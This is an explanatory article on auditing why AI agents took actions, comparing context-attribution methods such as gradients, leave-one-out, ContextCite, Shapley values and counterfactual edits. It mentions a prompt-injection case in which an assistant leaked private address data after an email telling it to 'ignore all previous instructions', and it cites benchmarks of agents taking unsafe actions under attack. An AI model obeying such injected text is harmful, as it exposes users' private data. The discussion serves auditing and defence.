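The method differentiates $J$ with respect to each history token's embedding and adds up the absolute values. It then raises the scores of tokens whose embeddings resemble the words of the question, and combines the token scores within each step of the history. The absolute values discard the direction of the influence, so a message that argued against an action can rank as highly as one that prompted it. The adjustment for resemblance doesn't depend on the choice, so the final ranking mixes the sensitivity of $J$ with relevance to the question.

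Liu and colleagues evaluated the rankings on A³Bench, their benchmark of 1,396 audit questions. The questions concern customer-service runs and runs in which agents encounter malicious instructions. They are split almost evenly among the four relations of policy, argument origin, failure and unsafe behaviour. GPT-4.1 was the acting model for 1,141 questions and Qwen3.5-9B for the other 255. The median history before the action has about 23 steps.

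Each question is annotated with one source and any later steps that carried the relevant basis to the action. The source is the step or policy clause where that basis first took effect. GPT-5.6 drafted the annotations, and people reviewed them. For 17.6% of the sources, at least one reviewer flagged the annotation, always because another reading was plausible, and the reviewers then agreed on a final label.

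The main test used 1,041 of the GPT-4.1 questions. Liu and colleagues compared their gradient method with leave-one-out, which removes one step at a time, and ContextCite, which removes random sets of steps and fits a linear model to the results. Each cell gives the percentage of questions for which the annotated source ranked first, then the percentage for which it ranked in the top three.

| Small model | Leave-one-out | ContextCite | Question-based gradient |
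|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 45.2 / 62.4 | 42.4 / 57.8 | 37.8 / 70.9 |
| Granite 3.3-2B | 32.5 / 50.8 | 37.6 / 54.3 | 57.3 / 77.1 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 34.3 / 52.0 | 36.9 / 55.1 | 53.5 / 74.9 |

On Qwen3.5-2B, leave-one-out ranked the source first more often, but the gradient method ranked it in the top three more often. The gradient method needs two forward passes and one backward pass per question, compared with an average of 41 forward passes for leave-one-out and 64 for ContextCite. It took 2 to 3 seconds, while the other two took about 10 to 16.

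The comparison isn't quite even, because the removal methods don't use the auditor's question. A simpler version of the gradient method that also doesn't use the question still had a higher mean reciprocal rank than leave-one-out on Granite (0.55 against 0.45) and SmolLM (0.57 against 0.46), but a much lower one on Qwen (0.37 against 0.56). This measure is 1 if the source always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. Using the question to set the alternative raised the gradient method's score by 0.09 to 0.13 on all three models.

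The rankings depend on the auditor's question. In one test on 40 runs, Liu and colleagues changed the question while keeping the run and the action fixed. The mean reciprocal rank of the original source fell from 0.67 to 0.51 when the question became vague, and to 0.36 when it asked about a different relation. The source for that different question had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.70.

### Does the stand-in find causes?

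Liu and colleagues' complete system combines the three small models. If all three rank the same source first, the system accepts it. Otherwise a fourth model, Qwen3.5-4B, reads the history and chooses among the leading candidates. The system identified 64.5% of the sources (95% confidence interval 61.2% to 67.8%), against 60.4% (57.3% to 63.6%) for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the four commercial models compared. The two intervals overlap. All four commercial models were older than GPT-5.6, which drafted the annotations. Combining the rankings without the fourth model identified only 57.2%, so the lead over Claude depended on a language model reading the evidence as well as on gradients.

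The average also hides large differences between the four relations.

| Question | Combined system | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy behind the action | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| Spread of a failure | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| Origin of an argument | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| Route to unsafe behaviour | 94.8% | 98.8% |

A gradient at the final action measures sensitivity to every copy of an argument in the context, but doesn't show which copy came first. This fits the system's weakness on questions about where an argument originated. In one run, a user asked a shop's agent to find their new address in past orders. The ZIP code first appeared in an order record at step 12, and the agent reused it at step 17 before updating the account at step 18. The system chose step 17 as the ZIP code's origin. In 73% of its errors on such questions, it chose a later mention of the right information.

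The method also had modest success on Who&When, a benchmark for locating the step that caused a team of agents to fail. It identified the exact step in 23.8% of automatically generated cases, compared with 19.1% for random guessing, and in 15.5% of hand-crafted cases, compared with 8.8% for the best competing method.

Tracing the visible record, as Liu and colleagues do, is different from finding causes inside the acting model. For example, the annotated source for a cancelled booking may be the policy clause requiring the customer's explicit consent. GPT-4.1 might have asked for consent even without that clause, because of its training, and the annotation would still be correct. To find out whether the clause made a difference, an auditor would have to remove it and run GPT-4.1 again. A³Bench instead scores a ranking by its agreement with the annotation.

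Their results on the Qwen3.5-9B questions support the same conclusion. The acting model's weights were open, so gradients for its actions could be computed from the model itself. Two Granite models reproduced those actions much less reliably, yet their gradients ranked the annotated sources higher than the acting model's gradients did. A model can evidently be good at finding the documented basis for an action without making the same choices as the model that took it.

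## Which change to the input would have changed the choice?

An auditor who runs leave-one-out on the model that acted can measure how the target changes when each context part is missing. If $N$ is the full set of parts and $f(S)$ is the value of the target when the agent reads only the parts in $S$, the score of part $i$ is

$$\mathrm{LOO}_i = f(N)-f(N\setminus\{i\})$$

The target can be the choice itself, because removing a whole message can change the choice even when a tiny change to the input can't. For an agent that samples its tokens, $f$ is the rate at which it makes the choice. An auditor who can see token probabilities can use fewer runs by feeding the model the recorded action and reading off its probability. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) notes that commercial interfaces typically don't give full access to these probabilities.

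### When every part is dispensable

Removing only the complaint from the toy refund agent's context lowers the score from 9 to 5. Removing only the memory lowers it to 6, and removing only the policy note lowers it to 7. The agent issues the refund in all three cases, so the leave-one-out scores are 0, 0 and 0. The gradient was also zero for each part, but the leave-one-out scores are zero because the two remaining parts always bring the agent's score to at least 5. This is overdetermination, where any one of several causes can be removed without changing the outcome because the others are enough to produce it.

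Removing any two of the three parts stops the refund, because the remaining part is not enough on its own. A flipping set is a group of parts whose joint removal changes the choice. The smallest flipping sets here are the three possible pairs.

To test whether a part of the input is necessary, the auditor removes it and checks whether the choice changes. To test whether it is sufficient, the auditor keeps only that part and checks whether the choice stays the same. The complaint, the memory and the policy note each fail both tests, although any two of them together are sufficient. With a real agent, the auditor also has to decide what else to keep when testing sufficiency, since an agent can't be expected to call a tool without its tool descriptions.

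Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a measure for such cases. They count how many other things would have to be different before the outcome depended on the cause in question, where those other changes alone must leave the outcome as it was. If the smallest such number is $k$, the cause's degree of responsibility is

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

Suppose a candidate wins a vote 11–0. No single vote was decisive, but if five supporters had voted the other way, the result would have been 6–5 and each remaining supporter's vote would have been decisive. So each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6, whereas it would be 1 for each supporter if the actual result had been 6–5. In the refund example, the complaint's degree of responsibility is 1/2 because it takes one other change, removing the memory, to make the refund depend on the complaint while leaving the refund in place.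 The same reasoning gives 1/2 for the memory and the policy note.

| Threshold | Leave-one-out scores (complaint, memory, note) | Smallest flipping sets | Degrees of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | All three parts | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| 5 | 0, 0, 0 | Any two parts | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 |
| 6.5 | 1, 1, 0 | The complaint, or the memory | 1, 1, 0 |
| 8 | 1, 1, 1 | Any one part | 1, 1, 1 |

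The degree of responsibility changes with the threshold, unlike the shares from integrated gradients, and at 6.5 it is zero for the policy note. But it doesn't reflect how much each part adds to the score, because it depends only on which combinations lead to a refund.

There is some evidence that the measure matches ordinary judgement. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) describes experiments on a group triangle-counting game, in which the measure was better than a simple counterfactual model at predicting how people assigned responsibility. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and alternative actions, so their measure concerns causal, not moral, responsibility.

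The result also depends on which variables the auditor includes. In one of their examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock hits it first. If the causal model records only who threw, each throw has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If it also records whose rock hit the bottle, Billy's throw gets 0 and Suzy's can get 1. The same ambiguity arises when two notes both favour a refund but the agent's reasoning quotes only one of them.

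Finding the smallest flipping set can take a lot of computation. A context with 20 parts has 20 single removals, 190 pairs, 1,140 triples, and more than a million combinations in all. When every variable has two possible values, even deciding whether something is a cause under Chockler and Halpern's definition is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

### Redundancy in real contexts

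Language-model agents often read the same thing more than once. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* describes repeated system and task instructions as common in prompts built from templates, and treats the resulting errors as a structural weakness of methods that score one part of the prompt at a time. Agents' stored memories can also overlap. *MeClear* (2026) proves that when two memories cause the same harm and either can substitute for the other, a leave-one-out score of zero doesn't rule out harm. An operator who kept every memory with a score of zero could therefore keep both harmful memories.

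Teams of agents have the same problem. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers a team in which every agent has an identical clone. If any one agent is removed, its clone still does the work, so leave-one-out gives the removed agent no credit.

A part of the context can also be redundant because the model learned the same information in training. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) bases a rule for labelling sources on this. If no part has a positive leave-one-out score, the rule labels all of them as covered by the model's prior knowledge. Two copies of a fact the model hadn't learned could also get that label, since removing either copy would leave the other. Removing both copies together would distinguish the two cases.

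Faster calculation doesn't solve this problem. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) presents an algorithm that estimates all the leave-one-out scores to within an error $\varepsilon$ using on the order of $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$ evaluations, however many parts there are. This could save a lot of computation on long contexts, but if the true scores of two redundant messages are zero, accurate estimates will also be close to zero.

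### The same removal on three scales

Suppose an agent's logit for a tool call exceeds the logit for its only alternative by 8, and removing one message lowers this margin to 4. At a temperature of 1, the removal leaves the greedy choice unchanged, lowers the probability of the call by about 0.018, and lowers the log-odds by 4. An auditor could truthfully report that the message made no difference, a slight difference or a large one, depending on which measure they used.

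For a choice between two options, the scale can't reverse the order of two single removals from the same context, because a higher margin always means a higher probability. It can create ties, as with the three zeros for the refund. The scale also affects whether effects add up. Suppose a second message also contributes 4 to the margin, so that removing both messages lowers it from 8 to 0. On the log-odds scale, each removal has an effect of 4, whichever comes first. On the probability scale, the first removal has an effect of 0.018 and the second 0.482. These effects differ because the two removals start at different points on the curve, not because the messages interact.

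Comparing choices shows whether a deterministic agent would have acted differently, and comparing probabilities shows how much less often a sampling agent would have taken the action. Comparing log-odds can reveal that a message pushed towards an action even when other messages had already made that action almost certain. In the toy agent, each removal on its own lowers the score, but none stops the refund. The toy agent's score is a sum of its parts, though, whereas a real model's log-odds might barely change if one of two identical instructions were removed.

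The probability of a complete tool call is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so removing part of the input can lower it sharply by making a different phrasing of one argument more likely. The agent might still have called the same tool with much the same effect.

### Learning from random removals

To fit a linear model to random removals, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, usually treat each sentence of the context as a part. A random list of ones and zeros, $v$, determines which sentences stay, with each sentence equally likely to stay or go. The language model then reads the shortened context and assigns a probability to its original response. After $n$ such trials, ContextCite fits a linear formula to the log-odds $g(v)$ of that probability:

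$$\min_{w,b}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(g(v_j)-b-w\cdot v_j\big)^2+\lambda\sum_i |w_i|$$

The weight $w_i$ is the score of sentence $i$. The final term penalises large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero, a technique called LASSO. Because a response usually depends on only a few sentences, the method can work with fewer trials than sentences. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 trials were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Two sentences accounted for most of the response, and the effect of removing both was close to the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

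The log-odds suit a linear formula because they can take any value, while a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. The choice of scale also determines what the weights mean. If we ignore the penalty and fit the formula to all eight possible contexts of the toy refund agent, the weights are 4, 3 and 2 when the target is the score, but all 1/2 when the target is the refund decision. The decision weights are equal because including any one part raises the share of contexts that lead to a refund from one quarter to three quarters. At a threshold of 6.5, the policy note's weight for the decision falls to zero.

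Removing random parts of the input detects redundancy that leave-one-out misses. If either of two copies of an instruction is enough to raise the log-odds by 6, leave-one-out gives each copy a score of 0, while a fit to all four combinations of keeping and removing them gives each a score of 3. But the fit is linear, so it can't represent "either one is enough", and its prediction for each combination is off by 1.5.

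Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, using up to 1,000 examples from each of three summarisation and question-answering datasets. They measured how far the response's probability fell when they removed the highest-scoring sentences, and whether the scores predicted the effects of new random removals. With 32 trials, ContextCite matched or outperformed leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and a measure of textual similarity. It also ranked a malicious instruction hidden in the context as the most influential source in more than 95% of successful attacks.

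These tests used documents, and an agent's history is harder to cut up. Removing half of it at random can leave a tool result without the call that produced it, or a reply without the message it answers. The model's behaviour on such a broken record may not resemble its behaviour in the original run.

### Revealing the history in order

Qian and colleagues keep the history in order and reveal it one component at a time. After each component, they calculate the log-probability of the action the agent eventually took. If $a$ is the action and $C_{\leq i}$ is the history up to component $i$, the gain from that component is

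$$g_i=\log p(a\mid C_{\leq i})-\log p(a\mid C_{\leq i-1})$$

They then examine the sentences in the components with the largest gains. For a sentence $s$ in a history $H$ that ends with its component, they calculate a drop, which tests necessity, and a hold, which tests sufficiency:

$$\mathrm{Drop}(s)=\log p(a\mid H)-\log p(a\mid H\setminus s)$$

$$\mathrm{Hold}(s)=\log p(a\mid s)-\log p(a\mid H)$$

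The sentence's final score is the sum of the two scores. The terms for the full history cancel, leaving $\log p(a\mid s)-\log p(a\mid H\setminus s)$, which compares how well the sentence alone predicts the action with how well the rest of the history predicts it. Including the hold score helps with redundancy, because a sentence that duplicates another can still have a high hold score. But the hold score depends on how the model responds to a single sentence without its context, an input the agent never faced.

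Qian and colleagues constructed eight cases with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In one, a financial assistant told to be extremely frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The largest gain came from an earlier message in which the user described an expensive laptop as a success, and the top-ranked sentence was about the laptop helping the user earn $800. In another case, an assistant sent private address data to a stranger after reading an email. The method traced the action to the email, specifically to the sentence that began by telling the assistant to ignore all previous instructions.

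Five people marked the sentences most likely to have contributed to each action, and Qian and colleagues counted only the sentences that all five had marked. Drop and hold ranked one of these sentences first 93.75% of the time, while leave-one-out and ContextCite each did so 81.25% of the time. There were eight cases, so the gap of 12.5 percentage points equals one case. As with A³Bench, the comparison measures agreement with annotators.

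The gains depend on the order of the history. If the toy refund agent reads the complaint, then the memory, then the policy note, its score rises from 0 to 4, 7 and 9. It would not issue a refund until it had read the memory, so the gains in the decision are 0, 1 and 0. If it read the memory first, then the policy note and then the complaint, the policy note would get all the credit. With these numbers, the credit always goes to the part read second.

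An auditor might want a result that depends on the order in which parts of the input are changed, to find when the evidence became sufficient. But that result doesn't measure how much each part mattered. Averaging over all possible orders is one way to remove the dependence on order.

### A test on 1,351 agent runs

In *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on a much larger scale. Their benchmark contains 1,351 trajectories from three existing collections, covering work such as banking, travel booking and software development. Many of the trajectories include deliberate attacks. Each ends in an action that serves the user's task, an unsafe action or a refusal. Language models helped annotate which component was the root cause of each outcome. The benchmark treats a tool call and its result as a single component.

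One baseline calculates gains in order, as Qian and colleagues do. The other applies leave-one-out to the average log-probability per token. The table gives the percentage of trajectories for which each baseline ranked the annotated cause first.

| Outcome | Trajectories scored | Gains in order | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action serving the task | 409 | 62.1% | 37.2% |
| Unsafe action | 531 | 34.1% | 54.1% |
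| Refusal | 409 | 15.4% | 69.7% |
| All | 1,349 | 36.9% | 53.7% |

Neither baseline is reliable enough to settle a dispute about a particular run, and which one is better depends on the kind of action being explained. Accuracy also depends heavily on the distance between the cause and the action. Leave-one-out ranked the annotated cause first 94.6% of the time when it came immediately before a refusal, but 44.6% of the time when at least one other component lay in between. For unsafe actions, the figure fell from 85.2% to 36.8%.

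For actions that served the task, both baselines were right in all 117 cases where the user's instruction came immediately before the action, but the only other candidate in those cases was the system component. In the other 292 cases, leave-one-out ranked the annotated cause first 12.0% of the time, compared with 46.9% for gains in order. Redundancy is a plausible explanation. After several steps, the agent's own messages and tool calls usually show what the user wanted, so deleting the original request still leaves plenty of evidence for the next action. Chen and colleagues' version of leave-one-out keeps those later steps as recorded, whereas rerunning them without the request might have produced a completely different run.

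Some unsafe actions also have annotated chains of contributing steps. Leave-one-out was better at finding the steps that carried out the unsafe behaviour. In the Canary collection, for example, its top three components included 89.7% of these steps on average, against 66.0% for gains in order. Gains in order did better at finding the steps through which an attacker's influence spread in two of the three collections. This fits the difference between the methods, since an early step can make an action much more likely when it first appears but no longer be needed by the end.

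These annotations don't come from interventions either, so a low score doesn't always indicate an error. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some trajectories have other plausible explanations.

### When the same token means a different action

If an auditor replaces part of the situation instead of deleting it, the agent's options may change meaning. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi et al., 2025) gives the example of a text game in which an agent meets a bear in the woods and chooses option 2, which is to hide. In a changed version, the agent meets a lion in the jungle, and option 2 is to face the lion. If the agent picked option 2 again, a comparison of tokens would find no change, even though its behaviour would be the opposite.

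The problem is worse for methods that try to reconstruct what would have happened in a particular sampled run. These methods treat sampling as adding a random number to each token's logit and choosing the highest total. They infer which random numbers could have led to the observed token, then reuse them with the logits from the changed situation. This always makes the observed token more likely than in a fresh sample. In the game, having seen the agent hide from the bear would lead the method to assign a higher probability to the agent facing the lion.

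Pona and colleagues instead carry over the meaning of the action. A human expert, a trained classifier or another language model first assigns the action to a category, such as cautious or courageous. The method infers the random factors that could have led to that category, and uses them to predict the category in the changed situation. It then converts the category back into actions:

$$P(a'\mid y',s')=\frac{P(y'\mid s',a')\,P(a'\mid s')}{P(y'\mid s')}$$

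Here $s'$ is the changed situation, $a'$ is a possible action in it, and $y'$ is the predicted category. An action becomes more likely if the agent was already inclined to take it in the new situation and it fits the category. Because the agent hid from the bear, it becomes more likely to choose one of the cautious responses to the lion, whatever their numbers. The method needs only samples from the model, so it also works on closed models.

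In one experiment, Pona and colleagues altered GPT-2 XL's internal states to make 250 biographies more typical of women than of men. The person's most probable profession changed in 40% of cases with the token-based method and in 4% with their own method. In another test, they replaced a word in the prompt, and the dominant emotion of the text changed in 32% of cases with the token-based method and in 2% with theirs. When another language model chose the categories, these figures were 54% and 27%.

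These results show that the method works as designed, but not that its predictions are correct. The method assumes that the observed category carries over into the changed situation, so a low rate of change is partly a result of that assumption. The categories must be narrow enough to preserve differences that matter, but broad enough to avoid bringing back the problem with tokens. For an agent with tools, a useful category might be "money leaves the company's account", which could cover several tool names and exclude some uses of each.

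Pona and colleagues prove that averaging their counterfactuals over the random factors gives the same probabilities as running the agent in the changed situation. An auditor who only needs to know how often the agent would have acted differently can therefore run it many times in that situation and group the results by meaning, without reconstructing the randomness of the original run.

### Asking the model what would have changed its mind

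All these methods need extra runs. Asking the model which change would have led it to choose differently would take less compute. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on this task. The models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a house cost more than $1.5 million, and whether a patient had heart disease. Each case had only two to four features, so the researchers could collect a model's prediction for every combination of feature values and find the smallest change that would reverse a given prediction.

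They then asked each model to edit a case so that the model would have made the opposite prediction, and gave the edited case to the same model in a fresh conversation. An edit was valid if the prediction changed. With no further instructions, 100% of the edits by OpenAI's o3 were valid on all three tasks, but they were far larger than necessary. They overshot the smallest effective change by an average of 16% of the full range of the data for income, 42% for house prices and 50% for heart disease. When o3 had to make a house expensive enough to change its prediction, 46% of its answers were the largest house in the dataset, with the most floors, bathrooms and bedrooms. Such an edit is valid but hardly shows at what point the model's prediction changes.

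Asking for the smallest possible edit produced the opposite failure. On the income task, the average share of valid edits, those that changed the prediction, fell from 97.14% to 36.30%. The valid edits were now close to the minimum.

| Instruction | Valid edits on the income task, average of seven models | Exactly minimal edits, average of all models and tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Change the prediction | 97.14% | 2.89% |
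| Change it with the smallest possible edit | 36.30% | 14.9% |

Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91.4% of its invalid edits remained invalid under every wording, so unstable predictions don't explain the failures. Difficulty with arithmetic isn't the whole explanation either, since o3 always identified the nearest of four cases when asked to. In 30 reasoning records from a version of DeepSeek-R1, the researchers found no sign that the model tried to predict its own answer to the edited case. Telling it to make that prediction raised the share of valid edits only from 21.44% to 23.34%.

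In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) tested seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and found large differences between tasks. On film reviews, most models' edits reversed the predicted sentiment more than 80% of the time. On school mathematics, each model had to revise a problem so that its own answer would be a given number, and the share of valid edits ranged from 0% to 13%.

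Their results also show why the check needs a fresh conversation. A 24-billion-parameter Mistral model gave the intended answer to none of the mathematics problems it had revised when it saw them in a separate conversation. When the context still contained the original exchange, including the number it was supposed to reach, it gave the intended answer 86% of the time. An auditor who continued the original conversation would have concluded that the model's explanations were mostly right.

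These experiments used older models, and training can improve such explanations. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained models on the verified results of editing their prompts. The models became substantially better at predicting how an edit would affect their behaviour, including in a kind of test not used in training. Imperfect explanations can also be useful. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that models' explanations helped people predict what the models would do in altered cases, though the size of the benefit depended on how the researchers built those cases. An auditor can use a model's answer to decide which change to try first, and then run the agent with that change.

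## How is credit divided when several inputs act together?

If an auditor reveals the toy refund agent's context one part at a time, the part that comes second gets all the credit for the refund. The three parts can come in six orders, and each part comes second in two of them, so averaging over all orders gives each part 1/3 of the credit.

These averages are Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a way to divide what the players in a cooperative game earn together. For an AI agent, the players can be messages, tools or instructions, and the earnings are whatever target the auditor wants to explain.

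### The formula and its axioms

If $N$ is the full set of $n$ parts, and $f(S)$ is again the value of the target when the agent has only the parts in $S$, the Shapley value of part $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big]$$

The square brackets contain the difference that part $i$ makes when the agent already has the parts in $S$. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly those parts come before $i$. There are $|S|!$ ways to arrange the parts before $i$ and $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways to arrange those after it, out of $n!$ orders. The leave-one-out score is the difference $i$ makes when it comes last, and it enters the sum with a weight of $1/n$.

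The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four axioms, which *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking* (2026) lists as efficiency, symmetry, linearity and the dummy axiom:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to $f(N)-f(\emptyset)$, the difference between having all the parts and having none.
- Symmetry: two parts that make the same difference to every combination of the others get the same score.
- Linearity: if the target is a weighted sum of two quantities, each part's score is the same weighted sum of its scores for those quantities.
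- Dummy: a part that makes no difference to any combination gets zero.

Because of linearity, an auditor who has scored the same parts on 50 test cases can average those scores to get the correct scores for the average outcome.

The axioms do not specify $f$, which game theorists call the value function or characteristic function. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, stress that the Shapley values are unique only once someone has chosen $f$. In the refund example, the three parts get 4, 3 and 2 if $f$ is the agent's score, but 1/3 each if $f$ is its decision. For a real agent, $f$ could also be the rate at which it takes an action, or the log-odds of a tool's name.

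The auditor must also decide how to leave a part out. One option is to delete it. SHAP, the best-known software for Shapley explanations, instead estimates the model's average output over the values that the missing features could have taken. Much of the dispute over Shapley values concerns this choice.

### Counting decisive votes

Suppose the outcome is yes or no, and adding parts can turn it from no to yes but never back. In every order of adding the parts, exactly one part, called the pivotal part, turns the outcome to yes. Each part's Shapley value is the proportion of orders in which it is pivotal. In voting, this proportion is called the Shapley–Shubik index and measures each voter's power. The refund agent works like a committee whose members hold 4, 3 and 2 votes, and its threshold is the number of votes needed to pass a motion.

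| Threshold | What the refund needs | Leave-one-out scores (complaint, memory, note) | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | The complaint, or both other parts | 0, 0, 0 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| 5 | Any two parts | 0, 0, 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| 6.5 | The complaint and the memory | 1, 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| 8 | All three parts | 1, 1, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

At a threshold of 4, the complaint is pivotal whenever it comes first or second, which happens in four of the six orders. The memory or the policy note is pivotal only when it comes second and the complaint comes last. Leave-one-out doesn't show the complaint's larger role because the memory and the policy note together can replace it.

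Shapley values have the opposite weakness at thresholds of 5 and 8. Each part scores 1/3 at both thresholds, but at 5 the agent would still issue the refund if any one part were removed, and at 8 it needs all of them. From the Shapley values alone, an auditor couldn't tell whether removing the complaint would have stopped the refund. The Shapley calculation adds only whole parts, so at 6.5 it gives the policy note zero, whereas integrated gradients gave it 2/9 of the credit.

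Calculating the exact values requires evaluating all $2^n$ combinations of the parts. Létoffé and colleagues note that the problem is #P-complete even for weighted voting, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Dynamic programming works well when the votes are small whole numbers, but it needs a visible list of votes, which an agent doesn't have.

Sampling random orders gives an estimate with far fewer runs. If adding parts can only turn a yes-or-no outcome on, 100 random orders give each score a standard error of at most 0.05. In each order, the auditor can find the part that turns the outcome on by repeatedly halving the list. With 20 parts, this takes about five runs per order, or 500 in total. If some parts can also turn the outcome off, such as a note forbidding refunds, the auditor has to add the parts one at a time, which takes about 1,900 runs. A part's score can then be negative.

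The Banzhaf index, an alternative mentioned by Létoffé and colleagues, gives equal weight to every combination of the other parts instead of every order. At a threshold of 5 it gives each part 1/2, so the scores add up to 1.5 rather than 1. A linear formula fitted to all eight contexts, as in the unpenalised version of ContextCite, gives the same three scores. KernelSHAP, an estimation method that *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking* describes, also fits a linear formula but weights the combinations differently, and its exact solution is the set of Shapley values. Much of the difference between these scores therefore comes from how heavily each method weights small, medium and large contexts.

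### Interactions between parts

A Harsanyi interaction measures what a group of parts produces together beyond what its smaller subgroups already account for. For a group $T$, it is

$$I(T)=\sum_{S\subseteq T}(-1)^{|T|-|S|}f(S)$$

For two parts $a$ and $b$, this is $f(\{a,b\})-f(\{a\})-f(\{b\})+f(\emptyset)$. The interactions of all the non-empty groups add up to $f(N)-f(\emptyset)$, and splitting each one equally among its members gives the Shapley values:

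$$\phi_i=\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{I(T)}{|T|}$$

Interactions can distinguish the two refund rules that had the same Shapley values.

| Threshold | Single parts | Pairs | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Complaint 1, others 0 | Memory and note 1, others 0 | −1 |
| 5 | 0 each | 1 each | −2 |
| 8 | 0 each | 0 each | 1 |

At a threshold of 8, the only interaction is among all three parts, and it equals 1. At a threshold of 5, any two parts are enough for a refund, so each of the three pairs has an interaction of 1. These add up to 3, but the refund counts only once, so the three-way interaction is −2. The memory receives half of the interaction for each of its two pairs and a third of the three-way interaction, which gives $\tfrac12+\tfrac12-\tfrac23=\tfrac13$. Its share at a threshold of 8 is also $\tfrac13$, a third of the three-way interaction.

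The sign of a single interaction may not show whether the agent needs every part or just one. At a threshold of 1, any part alone triggers the refund, yet the three-way interaction is +1, the same as when the agent needs all three. The two cases differ only in the smaller groups. At a threshold of 1, each single part has 1 and each pair has −1. When the target is the agent's score instead of its decision, the single parts have 4, 3 and 2, and there are no interactions.

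When there are few players, researchers can test every combination on a real agent. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, did this with five components: an instruction to plan, access to tools, a working memory, instructions to reason step by step, and a prompt to reflect after each step. The value of a combination was the quality of the agent's answers on either HotpotQA, whose questions require information from several documents, or GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems. Both measures run from 0 to 1. For Llama-3.1-8B, the exact Shapley values over all 32 combinations were as follows.

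| Component | HotpotQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | +0.177 | +0.194 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +0.028 | +0.023 |
| Reflection | +0.004 | +0.065 |
| Memory | −0.016 | +0.015 |
| Planning | −0.029 | −0.057 |

These averages can mislead a developer who is deciding whether to add a component to a particular agent, because they cover 32 agents, most of which nobody would build. The developer needs a direct comparison of that agent with and without the component. Reflection has an average value close to zero on HotpotQA, but when Liu added it to an agent that had only tools, the average score over ten repetitions fell from 0.233 to 0.193. For the larger Llama-3.1-70B, the same addition raised the score from 0.369 to 0.441, though Liu ran that comparison only once.

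Liu also found a three-way interaction of +0.175 on HotpotQA (95% confidence interval 0.004 to 0.352), but calls it exploratory. Calculating a three-way interaction requires adding and subtracting eight measurements, each with its own error, so interactions among several components are hard to measure precisely. There are also many of them, since every group of components has one.

### Scoring an agent's tools

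*AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) treats an agent's tools as the players in a Shapley calculation. The method runs the agent on a prompt with all its tools, then with each tool removed in turn, and then with random subsets of the tools. A separate model converts each response into an embedding, a list of numbers representing the meaning of the text. The value of a subset is the cosine similarity between the embedding of its response and that of the original response, which is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction. The Shapley formula combines these values into a score for each tool. The agent can be a closed model because the method uses only its responses.

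Horovicz sets the sampling ratio to one half, so the method tests about half of the subsets that the leave-one-out runs don't cover. For eight tools, that is about 130 runs instead of 256. The experiments used GPT-4o-mini and eight tools from the API-Bank benchmark, including a calculator, a stock-price lookup and a Wikipedia search. None of the tests Horovicz describes offered all eight tools at once.

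To test consistency, Horovicz ran the method three times on nine prompts with three tools available. The average cosine similarity between the sets of scores from different runs was 0.945, and the expected tool always ranked first. For the prompt "Calculate (5+6)\*3", the calculator scored between 0.74 and 0.98. Removing the highest-scoring tool reduced the similarity to the original response by an average of 0.67, compared with 0.05 for the lowest-scoring tool. Horovicz then added four irrelevant tools, such as a music player and a hotel-booking service, to the original three. The expected tool averaged 0.53 and ranked first for six of seven prompts, while the irrelevant tools averaged 0.07.

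These results show that the method can pick out the tool an easy question obviously calls for, but they are weaker evidence for the scores themselves. The removal test measures how much the response changes when one tool is missing, which is the tool's leave-one-out score. AgentSHAP always calculates that score and includes it in the Shapley value, so some agreement is built in. A more independent test would check whether the answers were still correct, or whether the scores predicted the effect of removing tools on new prompts.

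The consistency test also used only three tools, so the sampling could vary little between runs. Three tools have eight subsets, and after the leave-one-out runs, a sampling ratio of one half adds just two random subsets. Variation in the model's own responses could still have changed the scores, but the result provides little evidence of how stable the sampling would be with many tools.

A larger problem for explaining an agent's choices is that the value function evaluates only the final response. Suppose an agent calls a calculator to add 2 and 2. The model would answer 4 without the calculator, so the calculator would score close to zero. That score can help a company decide whether to pay for the calculator, but it doesn't explain why the agent called it.

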